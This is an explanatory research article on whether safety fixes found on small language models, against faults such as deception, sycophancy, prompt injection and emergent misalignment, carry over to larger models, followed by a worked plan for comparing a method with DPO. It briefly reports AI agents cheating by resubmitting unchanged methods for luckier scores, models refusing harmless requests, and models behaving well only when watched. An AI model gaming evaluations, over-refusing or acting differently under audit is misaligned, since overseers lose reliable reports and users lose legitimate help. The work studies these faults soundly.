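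Among the model judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's (p = 0.068) and reduced Gemma's to chance. The first two could already answer most of the questions correctly without a debate. The questions therefore mostly tested whether a debate would make these models abandon correct answers, while for people they tested the ability to learn from a debate. An experimenter who wants a model to stand in for human judges should first check that its accuracy before debate is similar to theirs on the same questions.

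## Safety fixes tested on small models: what carries over to large ones

The 1-billion-parameter debaters in Guan and Hou's experiment may have failed because they were too small. Model size may also explain results in much of the research on fixing deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other misbehavior, because researchers usually compare their methods on small open models.

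Researchers test safety fixes on small models mainly because large ones take more compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of misbehavior. On models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, the agents produced 1,601 methods, each of which got about half an hour of training on one GPU. When the team moved to a 32-billion-parameter model, 12 agents with eight GPUs each worked for a week and submitted 341 trained models. That comes to about 47 GPU-hours per submission.

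Access also limits which models researchers can test. Anyone can download an open model, retrain it and examine its internals, while companies rarely allow this with their best models. Testing a method that changes pretraining requires training a new model from scratch, which few research groups can afford beyond a few billion parameters.

Experimenters also need a fault they can measure, and many create one on purpose. They might train a model on reckless medical advice or on code with security holes. Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained trait a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study. They know what caused the fault, and they can compare the model before and after the harmful training.

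A fault that took an hour to train into a model may also be easy to remove. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) took a 32B Qwen model that had learned to be less self-interested and trained it further on harmless examples. This could erase the learned behavior while leaving the model's general abilities intact. The behavior was desirable, but the idea for the test came from earlier work on model organisms. A comparison of fixes on model organisms therefore needs an arm that gets the same amount of training on harmless examples. If the fault disappears in that arm too, its removal is little evidence that the fix works.

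### Ten faults in five small models

Chen and colleagues used ordinary chat models that already misbehaved. They chose among five models from different developers and assigned one to each fault, such as Gemma 2 2B to deception and Qwen3.5 2B to sycophancy. A model qualified only if it scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark for that fault, where 1 is perfect behavior. A score above 0.9 leaves little to fix, and a score near zero may reflect a missing ability rather than misbehavior.

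For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained the model and shared their results. They knew the names of three to five benchmarks but never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

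A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this measure across benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is 32%. A method that makes no progress on even one benchmark scores zero.

Several benchmarks were needed because improvement on one did not reliably carry over to others. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes), the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other prompt injection tests, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, with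 three teams that each worked on a different benchmark. The winning methods brought almost no average improvement on benchmarks their teams hadn't worked on.

The agents were not allowed to train the target on text written by themselves or by any larger model, and another copy of Claude checked their code for this. Without the ban, an agent could have had a safer, stronger model write good answers for the target to imitate. The score would then have measured the teacher as well as the method, and the method would be no use for a developer's strongest model, which has no better teacher. 74% of the methods used answers from the target model itself. These methods are also easier to move to a larger model, because the same program can generate new training data from that model.

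To catch methods that made a model safer by making it less capable, the team tested general knowledge, math and instruction following. This check was lenient. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. For a score near 70% on 200 prompts, each interval extends

$$1.96\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/200} = 0.064$$

or 6.4 points, in either direction, so only a drop of more than 12.7 points fails. An ordinary test of the difference would detect a drop of 9 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Some of the gain in safety probably came at the expense of following instructions.

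### How far the methods carried over

On all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. For each fault, Chen and colleagues then chose, from the leading methods, the one that scored best on this held-out benchmark and ran it on a model with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters. The improvement persisted in every case.

The held-out benchmark had helped to choose the method, so the researchers added a test that played no part in the selection. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehavior and another scores the conversation from 1 to 10, with higher scores for worse behavior. The chosen methods did better than no training on almost every fault and at almost every conversation length, and the pattern was the same in the larger models.

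This is good evidence that recipes found on a 2B model can work on one a few times larger. The evidence doesn't extend to models of the size companies deploy, since even 4.7 times the largest target is only about 33 billion parameters. The main experiment also paired each fault with a single target model, so we can't tell whether the agents would have found the same recipe on another model family.

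The rankings carried over less well than the improvements. For two faults, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the benchmark ranking.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception, Petri score | Prompt injection, Petri score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

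The benchmarks separated bad methods from decent ones, but they barely distinguished the top-ranked method from one in the middle. An experimenter who can do only a few runs on a large model would do better to test several good methods that work in different ways than just the top-ranked one.

### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal for one of seven faults, under the same rules as the agents. The team implemented the ideas and trained each one with three seeds. On all seven faults, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

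The paper acknowledges that the researchers and the agents had very different chances of success. The researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 tested methods per fault. As with the unequal searches for preference losses, the longer search would tend to produce a higher top score by chance alone. If all the methods were equally good, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.0 for the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per fault. The capability check also removed many human ideas. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero, and a researcher who had seen that result could have tried a gentler version.

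For deception, the best human idea and the agents' winning idea both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would have without pressure. The agents also did about as well in 30 runs where they started from a human proposal as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Both results suggest that the agents gained more from repeated testing than from better starting ideas.

### New searches on larger models

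The team also had agents run week-long searches directly on two larger models, a 32B GLM model and a 72B Qwen model, and the agents reduced ten kinds of misbehavior at once. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the GLM model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the Qwen model. Because these were new searches, they show that the agents can find methods for larger models, but not that methods found on small models would have worked there.

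The easiest way to make a model look safer was to have it refuse more requests. On the 32B model, the best accepted method had a combined safety score of 21.6. Another method scored 48.0, but the team rejected it because the model had started refusing harmless requests. Without a check for such refusals, the team would have chosen this less useful model.

In a third search, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. This version had gone through some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 produced a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the early version's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had optimized for the same audit that produced this score, so 65% probably overstates how close the early version came to the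 released one. The audit also covers only ten faults.

### A fault that small models may not have

A fix can't show any benefit on a model that doesn't have the fault. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, a fault called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters.

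They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, with two seeds. The secure-code copy controls for harm that any narrow training might do. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and a judge rated the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code copy scored than the secure-code copy. It omits seven open models, which showed no consistent effect.

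| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base | 671B | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3 30B Base | 30B | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only two of the 12 open models showed the fault with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the correlation between model size and effect strength was 0.67. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.19 to 0.89, because there are so few models. The largest models account for most of the trend.

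According to Schreiber and Goldstein, researchers had tested each earlier fix for emergent misalignment on at most two models, none larger than 32 billion parameters. Training models of that size on insecure code rarely produces stable misbehavior. An experimenter who uses only one seed could easily credit a fix with removing misbehavior that would not have appeared with another seed.

Other training data gave a different result. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, including the small ones, and the correlation between size and misalignment rose to 0.90. A small model can therefore stand in for a large one in some experiments on emergent misalignment. But the medical data is much closer to the test, which has questions about harm and human safety, so the test may partly measure the trained behavior itself rather than its spread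 to unrelated topics.

Training intensity may confound the size trend. Schreiber and Goldstein set each model's learning rate by a rule of thumb, so larger models may have been trained more intensely relative to what they needed. In their experiments, cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. In five of the seven open-model runs that showed misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Any new fix should have to outperform both a lower learning rate and early stopping.

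### Separating size from safety training

Large chat models may behave differently from small ones because of their size or because their safety training worked better. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*) tried to separate these explanations. They trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO, with rewards based on simulated users' satisfaction. Half the users wanted approval for something harmful, such as drinking again, and the other half were open to good advice. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model behaved toward the first group.

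Larger models did less harm in a setting where the model acted as a therapist (the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84), but more harm in two other settings, general advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). Presenting the chatbot as a therapist in the advice setting removed the positive correlation. The correlation came close to the therapy setting's negative value only after the researchers also described the users' vulnerability openly and removed differences in the users' writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings but also to pick up subtle hints about what a user wants to hear. An experimenter who used only one of these settings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about at least one of the others.

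To find out where the protection in the therapy setting came from, Eshuijs and colleagues also trained two base models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B, in the same way as the chat models. The base models had received no prior chat or safety training.

| | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest models | High harm | Not tested |
| 7B | Little or no harm | High harm |

The 7B base models became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while the 7B chat models did little harm. Size alone therefore doesn't protect a model. Eshuijs and colleagues credit the 7B chat models' safety training, which makes harmful answers so rare that reinforcement learning seldom rewards them.

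This is a sensible control, but chat models have also learned to follow instructions and play a role, so safety training isn't the only difference between the columns. Chat training also didn't protect the smallest models. The most likely explanation is that safety training protects a model only if the model is large enough to absorb it. Testing this would require base models at several sizes and a repeat of the comparison in the two settings where larger models did more harm.

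Schreiber and Goldstein's results include a similar pair at 671 billion parameters, with the opposite pattern. Training on insecure code lowered the chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1's score by 3.7 points on average and the base version's by 1.8. Schreiber and Goldstein measured the harm done by bad training data, which can do more damage to a model that behaves well to begin with. Eshuijs and colleagues measured whether a model discovers harmful behavior by itself. Whether a base model or a chat model is the harder test for a fix therefore depends on how the fault arises.

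### The same fix at several sizes

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested one fix on three NVIDIA Nemotron models, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters. Before the usual chat training, they added a new word to each model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode named by that word. They then trained it to give dangerous advice with the mode turned on in the prompt, and tested it without the word. They hoped the model would link the bad behavior to the mode and behave well outside it.

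The method did not work consistently at 30B parameters. At 120B, it reduced dangerous advice from 49% of answers to 21%, and broader misbehavior from 41% to 17%. At 550B, it clearly reduced broader misbehavior but hardly affected dangerous advice.

The team had tuned the method only at 120B, so its failures at other sizes may be due to poor settings rather than model size. Even at 120B, the amount of training text made a large difference, with misbehavior lowest at 300 million tokens of the special documents and higher again at 1.8 billion. The best amount could easily differ at 30B or 550B, which is the same problem as with the ranking reversals among preference losses. A simpler method, telling the model during the harmful training that it is an assistant that gives dangerous advice, did better against dangerous advice at 120B and about as well against broader misbehavior.

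Another fix, from *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), outperformed the methods it was compared with at every model size tested. It inserts short labels into the pretraining text, each marking the passage before it as safe or unsafe. The model learns to label its own writing as it goes and to stop after an unsafe passage. Li and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch. At all four sizes, attacks succeeded less often on models trained this way than on models trained ordinarily or with the labels added only after pretraining.

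A ranking of methods that holds across a thirtyfold range of model sizes is much better evidence about larger models than a win at one size. The winner's margin is harder to predict. The version with labels added only after pretraining improved quickly at recognizing unsafe text as models grew, though it was still behind at 4B. If it catches up in larger models, developers could avoid relabeling an entire pretraining corpus.

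### When a small model is a fair stand-in

To test a fix, a small model needs the abilities the fix relies on as well as the fault. A method that has a model check its own answers will look useless on a model that can't tell good answers from bad ones. A method can also rely on something present in the small experiment but missing from the large one.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe such a case. Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only the unreliable labels of a weaker one. The weak model was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. The measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

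$$\frac{\text{trained model} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

The best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand scored 0.23, while the agents' best method scored 0.97. Another of the agents' top methods, which scored 0.78, corrected the weak model's labels using how strongly the untrained 4B model preferred one answer to another.

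Wen and colleagues then tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system and a different set of preference data. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The base model's preferences on the new data were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that their way of eliciting those preferences was too crude, since they tried only a single-letter choice between A and B. The trial changed the model, the data and the training system together, so it can't show that size was the problem. Running the method on the 4B model with the production data would have been an inexpensive way to narrow down the cause.

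Small models are most useful for investigations that need many controlled runs. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a 4B model to put its answers to math questions in a box, then tested whether it would also box other answers. It did so 10.3% of the time when trained on examples alone, and 94.5% when each training answer began with a sentence stating the rule. A neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes still raised the rate to 62.5%, so the model's understanding of the rule can't explain the whole increase. They have no explanation for the neutral sentence's effect. Few teams would pay to run this control on a large model, and without it they would probably attribute the whole increase to the model understanding the rule.

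Some findings from small models do hold in larger ones. De la Fuente and Conmy found that training a 4B model on reasoning written by certain other models lowered its score on difficult science questions. They saw a similar loss in a 32B model, and mixing in the larger model's own answers to unrelated questions recovered most of the loss while keeping the trained behavior. They had predicted this from smaller experiments.

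Small models are least informative about faults that depend on ability. A model that can't plan over several days can't misbehave in the ways that multi-day work allows, and Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only in such work. Recognizing a test also depends on ability. Before training, the 32B and 72B models in their searches showed almost no sign of suspecting an audit. A fix that works on such models could fail on a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching, and more experiments on small models would not reveal this.

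## What the cases share, and a worked plan for a new comparison

The table compares one main experiment from each of the eight cases. The last column gives the broadest claim the design supports, which is sometimes narrower than the researchers' conclusion.

| Experiment | Held fixed | Varied | Models | Reward or judge | Widest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimization (Gao and colleagues) | Policy, 90,000 labeled pairs | Size of the proxy reward model | GPT-3 family: 1.2B policy, proxies of 3M to 3B | 6B gold reward model | In this family, larger proxies withstand more optimization |
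| Choice of reward model (Razin and colleagues) | Training algorithm | Reward model, starting policy | Pythia and Llama 3.2, 1B to 3B | Gold reward model | The best reward model depends on the policy |
| PPO against DPO (Ivison and colleagues) | Starting model, preference labels | Algorithm, dataset | Tulu 2 13B | 13B reward model for PPO; 11 benchmarks | With equal labels, PPO is slightly ahead on this policy |
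| Preference losses (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | SFT, preference data, search method | Loss | Llama 3B and 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B | Model judges; known answers in math | In chat at 7B and 8B, pairwise losses beat pointwise ones |
| Four model sizes (Li) | Code, training problems, learning rate | Method, size | Qwen 2.5 Instruct, 0.5B to 7B | Known answers in a strict format | A ranking from small models may not hold at 7B |
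| Random rewards (Shao and colleagues) | Algorithm (GRPO) | Reward, base model | Ten models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families | Known answers | A large gain on one Qwen model is weak evidence that the reward taught it anything |
| Debate (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) | Debaters, questions | Protocol, judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as agent, four judges | Known answers | Debate helps most judges who can't see a text that the debaters can read |
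| Safety fixes (Chen and colleagues) | Training budget, benchmarks | Training method | Five chat models of 2B to 7B, then models up to 4.7 times larger | Benchmarks and an AI auditor | A fix found on a small model can work on one a few times larger |

### What changed the winner, and what changed only the margin

Several choices reversed a ranking. Model size reversed the order of SFT and the preference methods in Li's experiments, and the policy's earlier training reversed the order of Razin and colleagues' reward models. PPO moved ahead of DPO on code with better settings. SimPO lost first place at 7B under a looser matching rule, and consultancy moved ahead of debate on the hidden-article tasks when the consultant could choose a side.

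The best method also depends on which quality the experimenter measures. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on five qualities. DPO and KTO did best on factual accuracy, PPO and DPO did best on safety, and PPO best balanced brevity with taking initiative.

Other choices changed the scores a lot but had little effect on the comparison. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, changing the dataset moved DPO's average score by almost 10 points, but PPO stayed slightly ahead on every dataset where they compared the two. A choice can reverse a ranking only if it affects the methods differently, so experimenters should worry most about choices that may favor one method, such as the learning rate, the starting policy and the answer format.

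The effect of model size differs across the cases. PPO's gain over SFT on code grew between 7B and 34B, while the advantage of online over offline training shrank slightly between 770M and 11B. PPO's performance relative to DPO also differs. It was slightly better in Ivison and colleagues' experiments but much worse on Spangher and colleagues' summaries. Comparing the papers can't explain either difference, because the data, tuning and judges changed too. The plan below retunes every method at several sizes in each of two model families on the same task, which none of the eight experiments in the table did.

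### Stating the claim

Suppose a team has invented a training method, A, and wants to know whether it reduces sycophancy more than DPO while keeping the model helpful. Testing one model would not be enough. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond the same way whether or not the user had suggested a wrong answer. DPO, one of their baselines, was extremely effective on Gemma 2 2B but did worse than every other method on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

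The team writes down its claim before choosing anything else. The claim is that, averaged over two model families, three sizes and two reward models, policies trained with A give in to mistaken users less often than policies trained with DPO, and are at most 2 points less helpful. The team also decides that it needs to be able to detect a reduction in sycophancy as small as 4 points.

Helpfulness here means accuracy on ordinary questions and willingness to accept a correction when the user is right. Without the test of corrections, a model that never changed its answer would look perfect. As a secondary measure, a model judge from another developer compares answers to everyday requests.

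### Choosing the preference data

A public preference dataset could distort this comparison. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, examined the data behind OLMo 3 7B. In nearly half of the pairs, a 32B Qwen3 model had written the preferred answer and a 0.6B Qwen3 model the rejected one. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO on the full dataset raised OLMo's rate of giving in from 12% to 32%, although the researchers found no pair that openly rewarded it. Training on only the Qwen pairs raised the rate to 35%, and swapping their labels lowered it to 0.6%.

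Six other preference losses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did, but imitating only the preferred answers raised it less than half as much. If A were an imitation method, this dataset would give it an advantage that might disappear with other data. Filtering wouldn't solve the problem, since sycophancy stayed just as high after Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 most suspicious pairs.

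The team therefore has each starting policy write its own answers, so that the preferred and rejected answers come from the same model. The prompts are multiple-choice questions from ARC, OpenBookQA and BIG-Bench Hard, the sources that Irpan and colleagues used. Each prompt includes a sentence in which the user favors one option, and the user is right in half of the prompts. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) similarly balanced its 1,000 training pairs to keep the model from learning to disagree with everyone.

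### Choosing a held-out test

The held-out test uses different questions and a different kind of pressure. The policy answers a question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, then the user objects. Blank and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 questions with 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. For each starting model, the team picks 1,000 questions that the model answers correctly before preference training and uses the same set for both methods.

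The test must leave room for a difference to appear. OLMo's rate before DPO was 12%, so it could fall by at most 12 points. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 80% to 92% for three models after SFT on another sycophancy test, which measures agreement with users' opinions. Those rates had little room to rise. The team can adjust the difficulty of its own test by changing the objections. Blank and colleagues found that objections naming a specific wrong answer made every model give in more often and mostly preserved the order of the models. Before any preference training, the team can pilot objections on the starting models to find a set that produces rates between 30% and 70%.

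The choice of test can also change the conclusion. Yang and colleagues argue that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. On their test of objections, which uses math and medical questions, DPO raised OLMo 3 7B's rate by only 3.3 points, from 60.5% to 63.8%. On Blank and colleagues' test, the rise was 20 points. A team that ran both tests and chose which one to report could support either view of DPO.

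### Choosing models and reward models

The two families are OLMo 2, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Qwen3, with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion. They come from different developers, and OLMo's pretraining data is public. The comparison needs at least three sizes to show whether the gap between the methods changes steadily with model size. The effect of DPO may also depend on size. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), DPO raised sycophancy less in a 32B OLMo model than in the 7B and 13B models, so the paper's method had less sycophancy to prevent.

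All six base models get the same SFT data, because Yang and colleagues found that models were already about as sycophantic after SFT as at the end of training. If the SFT data differed between model families, the team couldn't separate its effect from that of the family.

The two reward models come from different developers, were trained on different preference data, and are not built on Qwen or OLMo, the two policy families. Before using them, the team checks that each one usually scores a correct answer above a wrong answer that agrees with the user, because a reward model that favors agreement would make the policy sycophantic under either method. The team also checks that the scores vary enough between a policy's own answers. The team does not use either reward model in the final evaluation.

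DPO on fixed pairs uses a reward model only if that model labels the pairs, so in this plan the reward model labels them. For each prompt, the starting policy generates two answers with the user's opinion shown and two without it. The reward model scores all four, and DPO trains on the pair made from the highest and lowest scoring answers. If A also learns from pairs, it gets the same ones. If A instead samples new answers during training, the same reward model scores them. A then receives more scores than DPO, so the comparison controls for the prompts and the reward model but not for the number of labels.

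If DPO used existing human labels instead, it would be the same experiment under both reward models, and the design would have 18 distinct cells instead of 24. Entering each DPO run twice to fill the table would make three runs look like six.

### Counting the runs

Two methods, three sizes, two families and two reward models make 24 cells. Three seeds per cell make 72 final runs. Trying nine settings per cell, for example each of three learning rates with each of three values of β, adds 216 tuning runs, so three quarters of the 288 runs are for tuning. This total excludes the six SFT runs.

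The team can follow Irpan and colleagues' rule and choose the setting with the highest harmonic mean of two validation measures, the rate of resisting sycophancy and the accuracy on ordinary questions. A policy that resists sycophancy 90% of the time but has 50% accuracy scores 64, while one with 75% and 70% scores 72. The rule therefore penalizes settings that reduce sycophancy by making the model less accurate on ordinary questions.

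Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B runs took 24 to 48 GPU-hours each. If compute is proportional to model size, all 288 runs would take about 6,400 to 12,900 GPU-hours, or $19,000 to $39,000 at $3 an hour. Spangher and colleagues used about 30,000 hours on TPUs, Google's AI chips, for 3,500 runs at 2B parameters. At that rate, also scaled by model size, this plan would take about 9,200 TPU-hours. The 13B and 14B models account for 60% of the compute. If A takes eight times as long as DPO, as PPO did for Ivison and colleagues, the total would be 4.5 times as high.

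Pausing all nine tuning runs in a cell at 30% of training and finishing only the best three would save almost half of the tuning compute.

### What three seeds can detect

Three seeds are too few to estimate how much results vary between seeds in a single cell. The standard deviation of 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured from three runs has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Pooling the 24 cells gives a much better estimate if they vary by similar amounts. A pooled estimate of 4.4 would have an interval from 3.7 to 5.5.

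The main test therefore compares the methods' averages over all conditions, with 36 runs per method. The standard error of the difference between two methods, from seeds alone, is $s\sqrt{2/36}$, or 0.47 points if $s$ is 2 and 1.04 if $s$ is 4.4.

Seeds aren't the only source of error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates variation in a model's answers to the same question from variation due to which questions are in the test:

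$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between questions} + \text{variance between answers}$$

Adding training seeds or repeated answers does not reduce the first part, because every run uses the same questions. Comparing the two models question by question does reduce it, since similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang calculates that two models with scores near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing the results by problem and averaging repeated answers lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

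By Wang's rule of thumb, the paired difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 1.6 points with 1,000 questions and a rate near 50%. On MATH-500, the part of the standard error due to the questions was usually less than half as large as the part due to the answers. If the same holds for sycophancy, which Wang didn't test, the questions contribute at most 0.7 points. With the error from seeds included, the plan has 80% power to detect an average difference of 2.4 points if $s$ is 2 and 3.5 points if $s$ is 4.4. Both are below the team's target of 4 points.

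The team averages the results for each question over the 11 objections and treats each of the 1,000 questions as one observation, because a model that gives in to one objection on a question will probably give in to others.

Accuracy on ordinary questions is easier to measure, because MMLU has 14,042 test questions. On 13,000 of them, the difference between two runs that both score near 70% has a standard error of 0.57 points, even without pairing.

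### With a third of the budget

A third of the budget covers 96 runs. The table shows four ways to allocate them, each of which also takes about a third of the computing time. The last two columns use an assumed $s$ of 2 points and exclude the error from the choice of questions.

| Plan | Tuning runs | Final runs | Detectable average difference | Detectable change in the gap from smallest to largest size |
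|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 216 | 72 (24 cells, 3 seeds) | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| One reward model, tuning only at the middle size | 36 | 60 (12 cells, 5 seeds) | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Two reward models, tuning only at the middle size | 72 | 24 (24 cells, 1 seed) | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| One reward model, smallest and largest sizes only | 72 | 24 (8 cells, 3 seeds) | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| One reward model, middle size only | 36 | 60 (4 cells, 15 seeds) | 1.4 | – |

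Dropping one of the two reward models halves the number of tuning and final runs, but the team can no longer claim that A's advantage holds with both.

If the team tunes at only one model size, it can't explain a reversal between sizes. If A wins at 7B and loses at 1B, the cause could be model size or settings that suit only the 7B model. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) retuned its baselines for small models because their best settings could be very different from those at 7B and 8B. If the team also keeps both reward models, it has only one seed per cell and can't separate chance from real differences between conditions.

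Running every experiment at one size allows 15 seeds per cell and so gives a precise answer, but the results can't support claims about how the methods compare at other sizes.

For this question, the best of the four options is to keep the smallest and largest sizes and tune each method separately at both. The methods' ranking could reverse with size, which is a serious risk for a claim like this. The plan can detect a large reversal, and tuning separately helps avoid mistaking the effects of poor tuning for effects of size. The plan can't show the trend between the two sizes. If $s$ is 4.4 instead of 2, it can reliably detect only changes in the gap of about 10 points or more.

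### What to fix before the first run

The team should record these decisions, with a date, before it sees any result from the final runs:

- The main measure is the percentage of the 1,000 questions that the policy first answers correctly and then gets wrong after an objection, with equal weight for each of the 12 combinations of size, family and reward model. A policy that gets more first answers wrong has fewer chances to give in, so the team reports first-answer accuracy beside it.
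- The answer extractor is a fixed program, tested on outputs from the starting models and from pilot runs of both methods. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw a loss of 3.0 points in commonsense reasoning in all 12 of their fine-tuned models. It became a gain of 1.7 points when they asked the same questions in a constrained answer format.
- The stopping rule sets the length of training, how to choose a checkpoint on validation data, and the number of seeds. Runs that collapse stay in the results. Testing for significance halfway and again at the end, at 5% each time, would raise the chance of a false positive to about 8%. Rerunning a method until it gets a good score is worse. Of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues found among their AI agents' methods, 26 were resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.
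- The number of tests is three for the main claim: one for sycophancy and one for each part of helpfulness. All three must pass, so the usual 5% threshold needs no correction. If the claim is false, at least one test should fail, and that test has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. The team also tests whether the gap between A and DPO changes with size, family or reward model. Any of these three could produce a finding alone, so each gets a threshold of 0.05/3, or 0.017.
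- The result that would count as a failure also needs a number. Kirouane and Petrocheilos set such a bar for how much reinforcement learning should improve their model's obedience to an instruction to think in English. Obedience rose by 9.1 points, which they considered a real effect, but they reported that it had missed the bar.
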